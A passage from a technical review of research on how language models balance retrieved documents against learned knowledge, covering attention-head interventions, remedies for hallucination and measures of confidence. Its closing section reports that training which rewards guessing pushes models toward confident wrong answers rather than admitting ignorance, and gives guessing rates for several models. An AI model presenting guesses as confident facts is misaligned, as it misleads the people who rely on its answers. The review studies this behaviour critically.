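The simplest method is to switch off an attention head by replacing its output with zeros. Niu and colleagues did this to find heads that copy words from the prompt. A gentler method is to multiply the output of a head or layer by a constant, as ReDeEP's correction method does to strengthen copying heads and weaken feed-forward layers.

Researchers can also block attention between two positions. In the earlier example with invented scores, "Coldplay", "Beyoncé" and a third token had attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Setting the weight of "Coldplay" to zero removes its contribution and leaves the other two weights unchanged. Removing its score before the softmax step instead raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, because the weights must add up to 1. The choice of method matters when two names compete, because the second method also strengthens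 "Beyoncé".

Another method, patching, copies activity from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one word, then repeats the first run but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the second. If the answer changes, that head was carrying information about the word. Patching usually keeps activity closer to normal, whereas setting a head's output to zero may put later layers into states they never reach in ordinary use.

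### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, introduced the terms "memory head" and "context head". They gave two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. They used only countries whose capitals the models knew, so the parametric answer was always correct.

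They first switched off groups of neighbouring layers. Early feed-forward layers had a large effect on the answer and late ones had almost none. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the middle and late attention layers mattered most. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which early feed-forward layers add associations to a subject and later attention heads extract them.

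Jin and colleagues then blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt. When GPT-2 XL was about to answer "Paris", blocking its attention to "Rome" in the middle and late layers made "Paris" more probable. Blocking its attention to "France" in the same false sentence made "Paris" less probable. The model was evidently using the mention of France to recall the true capital.

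They estimated how strongly the learned answer and the answer in the prompt depended on each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads. They called the 5% of heads that mattered most for the learned answer "memory heads" and the 5% that mattered most for the prompt's answer "context heads". Each group mainly extracted the answer it was selected for.

This first ranking mixed the influence of different heads, so the researchers used patching to get a more precise one. To score how much a head contributed to the context answer, they ran the model on the false statement, then again with the city replaced by a placeholder. They then repeated the original run, replacing one head's output with its output from the placeholder run and holding every other head fixed. The head's score was the change in the gap between the two answers.

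Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, switching off the heads that worked against the learned answer raised the share of learned answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off the heads that worked against the context answer raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Attention heads therefore help determine whether a model answers from memory or from the context, at least for one-sentence conflicts about simple facts.

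The attention heads identified using questions about capitals also affected answers about other facts, though less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, switching off context heads raised the share of learned answers from 42.2% to 74.4% on questions about official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on questions about countries. On questions answered from five retrieved passages, the method increased the share of correct answers by an average of 6.2%.

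### Heads that change sides

An attention head with a fixed role should favour the same source however the conflict is written. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this in Gemma-2b with questions about capitals. Some prompts contained a single false sentence, and others contained a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer.

The table shows the changes in probability from switching off each of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer in the one-sentence test.

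| Head (layer, number) | Context answer: one sentence | Context answer: paragraph | Learned answer: one sentence | Learned answer: paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads reversed their role, which Li and colleagues describe as half of the leading "context heads" becoming "memory heads". These labels are confusing. Removing the heads made the context answer more probable, so by the definition Jin and colleagues used, all four were memory heads in the one-sentence test and two became context heads in the other. The result also covers only four heads, one model and one kind of fact.

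Removing whole layers also had inconsistent effects. The researchers looked for layers whose removal made the learned answer more probable with no conflict, with a false sentence and with a false paragraph. Only one of the 26 feed-forward layers and six of the 26 attention layers met all three conditions.

Interventions can also counteract each other. With the false paragraph, the learned answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most harmful component raised it to 0.12, and removing the three most harmful raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing a component changes the input to every later layer, so a head that was harmful before may become useful.

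Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE to avoid both problems. It uses only heads that have a consistent effect across the different kinds of conflict. It runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so that one change does not distort the next. With about five heads, chosen using four examples, JuICE could almost completely reverse a model's tendency to follow a false paragraph.

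These results don't support dividing heads strictly into two types. Individual heads can still have strong and opposite effects on a particular kind of prompt, and a few keep the same role across several kinds. The term "memory head" best describes what a head does with certain inputs. A head that favours learned answers in one-sentence tests may do the reverse with retrieved passages, which look much more like the coherent paragraphs.

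### Early and late attention to the context

Attention can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing what the feed-forward layers contribute. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied this in models that accept both pictures and text. They gave the models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question that either named the same subject or showed a picture of it. They kept only facts that a model could recall whether the subject was named or pictured.

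The models often stuck to their learned answers more when the question showed a picture of the subject than when it named the subject. The gap was largest when Gemma-3-12B was asked which country a building is in. It gave the learned answer 2.2% of the time when the question named the building and 83.0% of the time when the question showed it. The gap was much smaller for many other facts, and Gemma-3-27B showed little gap.

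To explain the difference, Paraselli and colleagues measured the learned answer's lead over the context answer in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters:

$$M = \ln P(\text{learned answer}) - \ln P(\text{context answer})$$

They then blocked attention from the subject's tokens in the question to the false statement, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. When the question named the subject, this greatly increased $M$, so attention to the statement had been suppressing the learned answer.

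To find out how blocking attention increased $M$, the researchers kept it blocked but replaced the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens with those from an ordinary run. This removed most of the increase. So in an ordinary run, early attention to the false statement makes the feed-forward layers supply less of the learned answer.

With a picture, the same block had little effect. The models seem to need more layers to recognise a pictured subject than a named one, and by then the feed-forward layers have already supplied the learned answer. The researchers also copied the picture's vectors from a late layer into the first layer, so that the model had a fully processed version from the start. The share of learned answers then fell towards the rate for named subjects, which supports this explanation.

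So far, this mechanism counts against the hypothesis, because attention to the context weakens the parametric answer. But $M$ often peaked when the block reached the middle layers and fell slightly when it extended further, though it stayed well above its normal level. Blocking late attention had therefore removed some support for the parametric answer. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that late attention to the context "may occasionally support" this answer, perhaps because the statement mentions the subject and the model adds learned associations to that mention.

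This is the closest any of these studies comes to a mechanism for the hypothesis, and the blocking experiment by Jin and colleagues fits it well. GPT-2 XL also used the mention of France in a false sentence to recall "Paris". A passage might therefore strengthen an old belief just by naming its subject, whether or not the passage agrees with that belief. This could happen even if attention did not favor matching text.

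However, the evidence for the late effect is weak. The drop was small and did not appear in every case. The researchers never blocked late attention alone, so the late layers always received vectors that the earlier blocking had already changed. They also blocked attention only from the subject's tokens, not from the position that produces the answer. Most importantly, the context always contradicted what the model knew. To show that matching text has a special role, researchers would need to block late attention alone and compare true statements with false ones.

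### Spreading attention evenly

Tests of remedies for hallucination also provide causal evidence, because they change part of a model and measure the effect on its answers. In *HICD*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) deliberately made attention worse by selecting heads that mattered for right answers and giving all their attention scores the same value. A head attending to $n$ tokens then gives each a weight of $1/n$, so it can't give useful text more weight.

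The method uses this impaired model as a warning. For each next token, it compares the normal probability with the impaired one:

$$P_{\text{new}} \propto \frac{P_{\text{normal}}^{\,1+\alpha}}{P_{\text{impaired}}^{\,\alpha}}$$

The method favours answers that depend on focused attention, and the constant $\alpha$ (not an attention weight here) sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the normal model gives "Beyoncé" a probability of 0.48 and "Coldplay" 0.45, while the impaired model gives them 0.60 and 0.20. If we ignore all other answers, setting $\alpha = 1$ raises "Coldplay" to 0.73.

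On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the method raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 77.6% to 84.2%. Switching the selected heads off entirely and making the same comparison gave 80.4%. The method did not always help with factual questions. On one measure of TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, it lowered LLaMA2-7B's score from 28.5% to 24.0%.

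Jiang and colleagues describe the impaired outputs as hallucinations, but they judged them mainly by how much the comparison improved the final answers and did not report how often the impaired model hallucinated. The results support the idea that focused attention helps models use a text. Spreading attention evenly would also remove any excess focus on text that matches a model's beliefs, so the results don't suggest that such focus causes mistakes.

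### Directing attention to relevant text

A more direct test moves attention from one passage to another. In *Making RALM Robust to Irrelevant Contexts via Layer Knowledge Guided Attention*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages. Most heads attended almost entirely to the beginning and end of the prompt. About 6 or 7% focused on the middle, where most of the passages were. Accuracy was higher when these heads gave more attention to relevant passages.

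The researchers then manipulated up to ten attention heads. Accuracy fell when they moved the attention of the middle-focused heads to irrelevant passages, and rose when they concentrated it on relevant ones. Forcing other heads to focus on relevant passages lowered accuracy, probably because it disrupted whatever those heads normally do. So attention to an irrelevant passage can cause errors, but the effect depends on which heads attend to it.

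They used this result to build a remedy. Extra trained components estimate each passage's relevance using information from the model's own layers, and the middle-focused heads scale their attention by that estimate. On Natural Questions, accuracy was 55.3% with this method, 30.9% with ordinary retrieval, and 35.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

The gain of 24.4 points seems to include the effects of both the attention change and the training. In the paper's test of individual components, the version without guided attention has exactly the same five scores as the original model with retrieval, so it appears to lack the training too. The manipulation of individual heads is better evidence, but it tested relevance and didn't distinguish irrelevant passages that stated the model's own answer from other irrelevant passages.

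### Amplifying what the model already attends to

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, change attention without any training. They first use ReDeEP's two scores to find the layers in which factual and hallucinated tokens differ most. In those layers, the method picks the context tokens that receive the most attention on average and treats them as anchors. Each head then compares every token's value vector with those of the anchors. If $S$ is the similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the head multiplies the token's attention weight by

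$$w = \alpha + (2 - 2\alpha)\,\sigma\big(\tau(S - 0.5)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, $\tau$ controls its steepness and $\alpha$ sets the lowest possible multiplier. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a steep curve, the tokens most similar to the anchors get about 1.5 times their normal weight and the least similar get about half.

The researchers tested three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions for which the supplied evidence was valid. The share of answers that agreed with the documents rose most on SearchQA, from 66.8% to 80.9%, and least on TriviaQA, from 61.8% to 63.1%. On HotpotQA it rose from 60.3% to 73.1%. The paper claims the best score on all six question sets, but its figures show another method slightly ahead on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Separately, on RAGTruth, GPT-4o rated the answers from the paper's method above those from ReDeEP's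 correction method in 56 to 61% of cases.

The comparison on the six question sets may be unsound. Shi, Xie and colleagues say they used the "faithful" examples, meaning questions where the model and the document already agree. Yet most of their comparison scores are identical to published scores for questions where the two disagree. If they tested their own method on different questions from the ones behind those scores, the gains would mean little.

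The method amplifies text that resembles whatever the model already attends to most. If that were usually a misleading mention of the parametric answer, the method should have made hallucination worse. Its success suggests that the most attended text was usually useful. GPT-4o's judgments of Llama2-7B's attention in the ReDeEP study also suggested this. But the questions all came with valid evidence, and misleading text is least likely to dominate attention under that condition.

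### Training attention on conflicting statements

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) comes closer to the question of belief, because its method treats text that agrees with the model's knowledge differently from text that contradicts it. The researchers gave models pairs of statements, one of each kind, and the two kinds produced clearly different internal vectors. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, on these vectors. It recognised conflicts with 97% accuracy on statements like those in its training data and about 80 to 89% accuracy on other question sets.

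An attention head can give more weight to text that matches the model's beliefs only if the vectors it receives contain some sign of the match. The probe found such a sign, but a probe can detect information that the model's attention heads never use.

The remedy, ProbeRAG, splits the context into single statements, removes those that seem irrelevant and marks the ones the probe classifies as conflicting. It then fine-tunes the model with an added penalty for giving the marked statements too little attention:

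$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P} (1 - \alpha_{ij})$$

$L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong tokens, $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight, and $P$ contains every pair in which token $i$ can attend to a token $j$ in a marked statement. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the attention term counts relative to $L_{\text{answer}}$.

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. On the ConFiQA questions whose contexts contain several false statements, the full method raised Llama's share of answers that matched the context from 22.5% to 87.7%. Without the attention penalty, the share reached 80.4%. Across the three models and five tests, removing that penalty lowered the score by 3.6 to 16.3 points. Training attention therefore helped, but other parts of the method accounted for much of the improvement.

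The probe's accuracy also mattered. On a measure of overlap with the expected answer, Llama scored 61.7 with no probe and 74.4 with a standard probe. With a random probe, which was right only half the time, it scored 60.3, so training a model to attend to arbitrary statements evidently doesn't help.

In these tests, the conflicting statement usually also contained the expected answer, so a probe that found the relevant statement might have worked equally well. The results therefore don't necessarily show a special role for agreement with belief. The researchers didn't train a model to attend to statements that agreed with its beliefs, which would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

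As $\lambda$ increased, attention to the conflicting statements rose until it levelled off near 0.5. Accuracy peaked when $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3, then fell. A large attention weight can therefore reduce accuracy even when it is on the text the model is supposed to use.

### Suppressing feed-forward layers

If feed-forward layers supply the answers a model learned in training, weakening them should make the model follow its documents more often. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama3-8B-Instruct, using questions that the model consistently answered wrongly and documents that contained the right answer. In layers 20 to 29, more feed-forward units were active when an answer contradicted the document. The researchers switched off the feed-forward part of the eight layers with the largest differences, then trained the model to rely on the supplied text.

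The table shows the average results over six question sets, in percent. The figures for the original model are averages of its published scores.

| Version | Gave the document's answer | Gave the old wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Layers switched off, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training, no layers switched off | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Both | 69.5 | 6.2 |

Switching off the layers clearly helped on its own. But after the model had been trained, switching them off barely changed how often it gave the document's answer and lowered the rate of old answers by less than one point.

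When Huang and colleagues combined the same training with switching off random feed-forward layers, the model gave the document's answer 67.7% of the time and the old answer 7.2% of the time. When they switched off attention layers instead, the figures were 68.4% and 6.8%. They conclude that feed-forward layers have the more central role in recalling parametric knowledge. Differences of less than one point are weak evidence for this, and switching off a whole attention layer also removes the heads that carry information from the document.

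The experiment shows that a model can keep a wrong answer partly because of its feed-forward layers. This supports the rival explanation that learned associations override the context even without matching text. But the two explanations are compatible, since Paraselli and colleagues found that attention to the context controls how much the feed-forward layers contribute.

### The cost when the document is wrong

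These remedies mostly make models follow documents more closely, which is harmful if the document is false and the model was right. In several tests, researchers used documents with deliberate errors and counted it as a success when the model repeated them, so the results measure this harm. The next table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false text.

| Intervention | Model | Test | Before | After |
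|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off memory heads | Llama2-7B | Capitals | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| Suppressing feed-forward layers, with training | Llama3-8B-Instruct | ConFiQA, single questions | 26.2 | 81.2 |
| Training attention on conflicting statements | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ConFiQA, single questions | 49.0 | 91.7 |
| Comparing with evenly spread attention | LLaMA-7B | NQ-Swap | 56.3 | 69.6 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models, questions and scoring differ. But in the capitals test, the model had answered every question correctly beforehand, so the intervention made nearly half of its answers wrong. A company that searches only a carefully checked manual might accept this, but the intervention would be a poor choice for a system that reads the open web.

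Suppressing feed-forward layers also makes a model less able to produce the correct answer when the documents don't contain it. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Without a document, the perplexity of the correct answer was 28 in the original model and 262 with the eight layers switched off. After the additional training, it was too large to display. With a document, switching off the layers still raised perplexity from 7 to 47, and the additional training then lowered it to 1.6.

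Directing attention to relevant passages is less risky when a search returns only irrelevant ones. When the researchers replaced every passage with an irrelevant one, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 42.7%, compared with a fall from 54.2% to 15.6% for RankRAG, another trained system. They did not test false passages that were relevant to the question, and an estimate of relevance gives no basis for rejecting those.

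Shi, Xie and colleagues also tested their method only with valid evidence. The method would strengthen a false passage if the model already gave it the most attention. It made answers 15 to 17% slower, and the methods that run a model twice also add computing time.

Switching off attention heads can make a model rely more on either the context or its memory. Switching off context heads raised Llama2-7B's share of correct capitals from 46.3% to 98.1%, and JuICE can also shift reliance towards either source. Someone still has to decide which source to trust, unless the model can judge this for itself. Training for calibrated confidence is meant to improve that judgement. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads they removed may serve other purposes, and they did not measure what else the models lost.

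### An intervention on matching text

Among these remedies, manipulating middle-focused heads and penalizing attention weights provide the clearest evidence that attention can cause or prevent errors in general, since accuracy changed when researchers changed where the model attended. None of the studies compared the same passage when it agreed with the model's belief and when it did not.

In one experiment, Jin and colleagues included text that matched what the model had learned in training. They gave GPT-2 XL a true statement about a capital, then a false one, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is Rome." The model chose the learned answer 97.6% of the time, a far stronger preference than any model showed on PopQA in the balanced experiments by Xie and colleagues.

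They then blocked attention to different parts of the prompt. GPT-2 XL had recalled "Paris" partly through the word "France" when the prompt contained only the false statement, but it mainly copied "Paris" from the true statement when the prompt contained both. Attention to matching text therefore helped produce the answer, which directly supports a limited version of the hypothesis's third claim.

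The experiment doesn't show that the model attended to "Paris" because the word matched what it had already learned. The template always put the true statement first, so the model may have favoured the first city it read. Ordinary copying could also explain much of the result. With only the false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the learned answer 59.2% of the time, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. Adding the true statement raised the odds to about 41 to 1, a factor of 28.

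Niu and colleagues found that mentioning a word in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt multiplied the word's odds relative to the correct answer by about 22, even when the model had no reason to believe the word was right. A boost of that size would take GPT-2 XL to about 97%. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and a share of answers across many questions isn't the same as the probability of one answer, but it suggests that a special preference for matching text isn't needed to explain GPT-2 XL's result.

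A control with a different name would help here, as it would for the names that Kortukov and colleagues added. Researchers could replace "Paris" with another wrong city, such as Madrid, show the statements in both orders, and check whether blocking attention to "Paris" changes the log-odds much more than blocking attention to "Madrid". The model's own answer was always correct in Jin and colleagues' experiment, so researchers would also need to test facts that the model had learned wrongly before drawing conclusions about hallucination.

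## Confidence measurements: whether context makes wrong answers more certain

The fourth claim in the hypothesis is that matching text (here, text that supports the parametric answer) makes a model more certain of a wrong answer. Several groups have measured how retrieved passages affect a model's confidence, but they did not separate matching passages from the rest. Their results can show whether context in general produces confident errors, but not whether agreement is the reason.

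### Ways to measure confidence

Researchers use five main measures:

- **Token probability:** the probability of the most likely next token, often the first token of the answer.
- **Entropy:** how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, $N$, gives a figure between 0 (certain) and 1 (every token equally likely): $H = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$.
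- **Agreement among samples:** the share of repeated replies that give the most common answer. If 12 of 16 replies say "Beyoncé", agreement is 0.75.
- **Stated percentage:** the confidence that the model reports when asked.
- **Hedging words:** a program looks for phrases such as "I believe" or "approximately" and treats an answer with few of them as confident.

Different measures of confidence can give conflicting results for the same answer. If a model assigns almost equal probability to "Beyoncé" and "Coldplay", repeated samples will split between the two names, but the model might still state a confidence of 90% and use no hedging words. A claim about "confident hallucination" therefore means little without a named measure, and *Shadows in the Attention* used the phrase without measuring confidence.

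### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Unlike the Martingale Score, it requires the correct answers. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

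Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence for six answers, of which three are right, and 60% for four answers, of which three are right. The first bin has a gap of 40 points and the second a gap of 15, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.40 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.30$. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't show this because it averages only the sizes of the gaps.

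ECE can also rise when confidence does not. If a misleading passage leaves the stated percentages unchanged but reduces the number of right answers in the first bin from three to one, the ECE rises to 0.50. The model is more overconfident because it makes more mistakes at the same level of certainty. A higher ECE is therefore not enough to support the hypothesis, which requires the model to become more certain of its wrong answers.

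The AUC, which is also used to score hallucination detectors, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones has a perfect AUC but is badly overconfident about its errors.

### Why attention on a passage is not confidence

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, even if no passage is useful. The weights show how the head divides its attention, while confidence depends on the final probabilities, after every layer has contributed. A head might put 95% of its attention on two names that support different answers, and the model might still give both answers similar probabilities.

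Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, found evidence of this gap in Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They studied questions that the models answered wrongly without a passage and correctly with one. Given the attention weights of all the heads, a simple classifier could tell the answer's tokens in the passage from the other tokens with over 97% accuracy, so attention evidently carries information about which text the model is using.

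But the model did not always answer correctly from that text. When it answered wrongly despite having the passage, it ranked the first token of the correct answer second to fourth in 43% of cases and in the top ten in 66%.

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, trained a classifier to estimate from attention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an answer was reliable. For each head and each retrieved passage, they compared the average attention to the passage with the attention to the whole context and to the answer so far. The classifier learned how much each ratio should count for or against the answer, and it detected inconsistent answers with a success rate of up to 77%. The researchers had to train it on answers that another model had already judged, which suggests that attention is not itself a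 measure of confidence.

### Three studies that seem to disagree

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, report that contradictory and irrelevant passages make overconfidence worse. They asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions and state their confidence. When the models were given passages from ordinary searches of Wikipedia, every model's average expected calibration error (ECE) across four question sets was above 0.4.

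To find the cause, they gave models a correct passage, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. These added passages contradicted the right answer, covered a related subject or were irrelevant. The table shows the average ECE for two of the models. Each range covers three positions for the correct passage.

| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
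|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| With two related ones | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
| With two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
| With two contradictory ones | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |

Contradictory passages did by far the most damage, yet average stated confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. The models were more overconfident because they made more mistakes, as in the second version of the worked example. Their stated confidence also no longer helped identify wrong answers. In the DeepSeek model, the AUC fell from 0.653 to about 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing. In Llama, it fell as low as 0.431 when the correct passage came first, which means wrong answers tended to have higher stated confidence than right ones.

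Related and irrelevant passages raised average confidence, although they added nothing useful. This is closer to what the hypothesis predicts, but the average combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the wrong ones became more certain. The effect on ECE was also small, especially in the DeepSeek model. Every prompt in this comparison, including the baseline, contained the correct passage. Kim and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o irrelevant text on its own and found that it lowered stated confidence.

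Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, used a different baseline, questions asked without passages. They tested a Llama model in English and a Qwen model in Chinese, mainly in versions with around 7 billion parameters. They used the Brier score instead of ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

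| Model and measure of confidence | No passages | Ten unhelpful | One helpful, nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, agreement among samples | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Llama, stated percentage | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Qwen, agreement among samples | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Qwen, stated percentage | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that unhelpful passages severely harm calibration. When confidence was measured by agreement among samples, the passages did severely harm Llama's calibration, but Qwen's score barely changed. When the models were asked to state their confidence as a percentage, adding ten unhelpful passages improved the score in both languages with all four prompts tested. The table shows results for one of those prompts.

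When confidence was measured by agreement, models given only unhelpful passages were strongly overconfident, but their confidence was also more spread out. Agreement was low for some answers and high for others, but accuracy on well-known questions fell so far that average confidence was still too high.

The scores leave out questions that the models refused to answer. In a related test, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 2.7% of questions when given no passages and 36.3% when given ten unhelpful passages. The score with unhelpful passages therefore covers fewer and perhaps easier questions, which complicates the comparison.

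Huang and colleagues measured confidence at the first token of the answer and found that wrong answers were less certain than right ones. With the passage in the prompt, the top token had an average probability of 0.25 when the answer was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. Average normalized entropy was 0.36 for wrong answers and 0.29 for right ones. With the models' vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is equivalent to choosing among about 42 equally likely tokens for wrong answers and about 20 for right ones.

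In five of the six models, the link between entropy and poor answers was also stronger with the passage than without it. By this measure, context did not usually make errors harder to detect. But the entropy distributions for right and wrong answers overlapped considerably, so some errors were still confident. First-token entropy is also a rough measure, because it can be high when the only uncertainty is whether the answer begins with "The" or with a name.

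### How far the results conflict

The studies disagree mostly because they compared different things. Liu and colleagues compared prompts that had extra passages with prompts that had only the correct one. Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with and without passages. Huang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same kind of prompt. A model can be less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, as Huang and colleagues found, and still be overconfident overall. For example, if its confidence averages 70% on wrong answers and 85% on right ones, but only half its answers are right, its average confidence is 77.5% and its accuracy is 50%.

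*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that stated confidence can be far higher than token confidence, so a model may state a high confidence percentage for an answer whose entropy suggests uncertainty.

Unhelpful passages made the stated percentages less accurate in Liu and colleagues' study but more accurate in Zhou and colleagues' study. The number of passages and whether the correct one was among them could explain this difference, but nobody has varied both together on the same model. Newer and larger models may also behave differently, since the main results of all three studies come from models with at most 13 billion parameters.

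The clearest case of context making a model both more certain and less accurate is still Kim and colleagues' experiment, which gave GPT-3.5 faulty solutions to arithmetic problems. The solutions did not have to agree with the model's original answers, so the result supports the idea that context can produce confident errors, but not the idea that models give more attention to text that matches what they already believe.

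### "Anchored Confabulation": does partial support raise confidence?

In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) comes closest to testing whether giving a model some of the evidence is worse than giving it none. Lathkar claims that giving a model one correct intermediate fact makes it more confidently wrong, and that giving it all the facts removes the problem.

The main experiment used 160 three-step questions. To find where the spouse of a film's director was born, for instance, a model must identify the director, then the spouse, then the birthplace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received five retrieved passages and the correct answers to none, one, two or all three steps. A program then rated the confidence of each reply based on its hedging phrases and density of names.

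Lathkar compared this rating with the results of a second retrieval system, which searches a network of linked facts. The paper's score is the probability that the reply to a question on which the second system did better is more confident than the reply to a question on which it did not. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to whether the second system did better. The last column uses a measure of confidence that also includes the reply's length, signs that the model had difficulty answering, and whether the reply mentions the names in the question.

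| Confirmed facts | With passages | Without passages | With passages, fuller measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.492 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.551 |

The first fact raised the score from 0.613 to 0.656 with passages but lowered it without them. Lathkar argues that the fact anchors the model's reasoning and the passages make the remaining steps, which the model invents, seem plausible.

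However, the score doesn't measure confident errors. The second system can do better on a question even if the first answer was partly right, and both systems can fail on the same question. More seriously, Lathkar set the labels using the replies Claude gave without any confirmed facts, and a question kept its label even if an added fact corrected the reply. The score could therefore rise even if the model made fewer mistakes.

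The paper tests each score against 0.5 but reports no test of the rise from 0.613 to 0.656. It gives the sizes of the two groups of questions as 99 and 61, so the standard error of a single score is about 0.045, slightly more than the whole rise of 0.043. A proper test would account for both scores coming from the same questions, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of questions on which the second system did better as 44%, although 99 of 160 is 62%.

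The result also depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet's score fell after the first fact on the fuller measure, while Claude Haiku's fell on the simple measure and rose on the fuller one. Llama-3.1-8B's score also fell, as did Sonnet's on questions with two or four steps. Lathkar proposes a law that predicts the rise will occur once the model has about a third of the facts. Lathkar counts the four-step result as a confirmation, although the law predicts a weak rise there and the score fell from 0.672 to 0.649.

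The underlying confidence ratings are more informative than the score. On the fuller measure, the first fact raised Sonnet's average confidence only slightly, by 0.022 on questions where the second system did better and by 0.024 on the rest, so the rise was no larger where the original answer was worse. Judged by the wording of the replies, the retrieved passages lowered confidence by much more than the first fact raised it. Average confidence fell from 0.882 without passages to 0.611 with them on questions where the second system did better, and from 0.866 to 0.522 on the others.

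Another result weakly supports the paper's claim. Lathkar sampled three replies from GPT-4o for each question and measured how much their words overlapped. After the first fact, this overlap rose by 0.027 on questions where the second system did better and by 0.003 on the others. The larger rise was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.069$).

Even a solid result would have left part of the hypothesis untested. The added facts were correct, and Lathkar did not check whether the model already believed them. The experiment also didn't measure attention, so "anchoring" describes a pattern in the replies rather than an observed mechanism.

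### Training that rewards guessing

A model's training alone can lead it to give confident wrong answers. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that hallucinations begin with statistical pressures in the first stage of training and persist because later training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than declining. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - c(1-p)$, and guessing pays only when

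$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure when a wrong answer loses one point, and more than 75% sure when a wrong answer loses three. Training that never penalises wrong answers more than refusals would encourage confident-sounding guesses whether or not the prompt contains matching text.

Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it could not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4%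 for Gemini 4 Argon.

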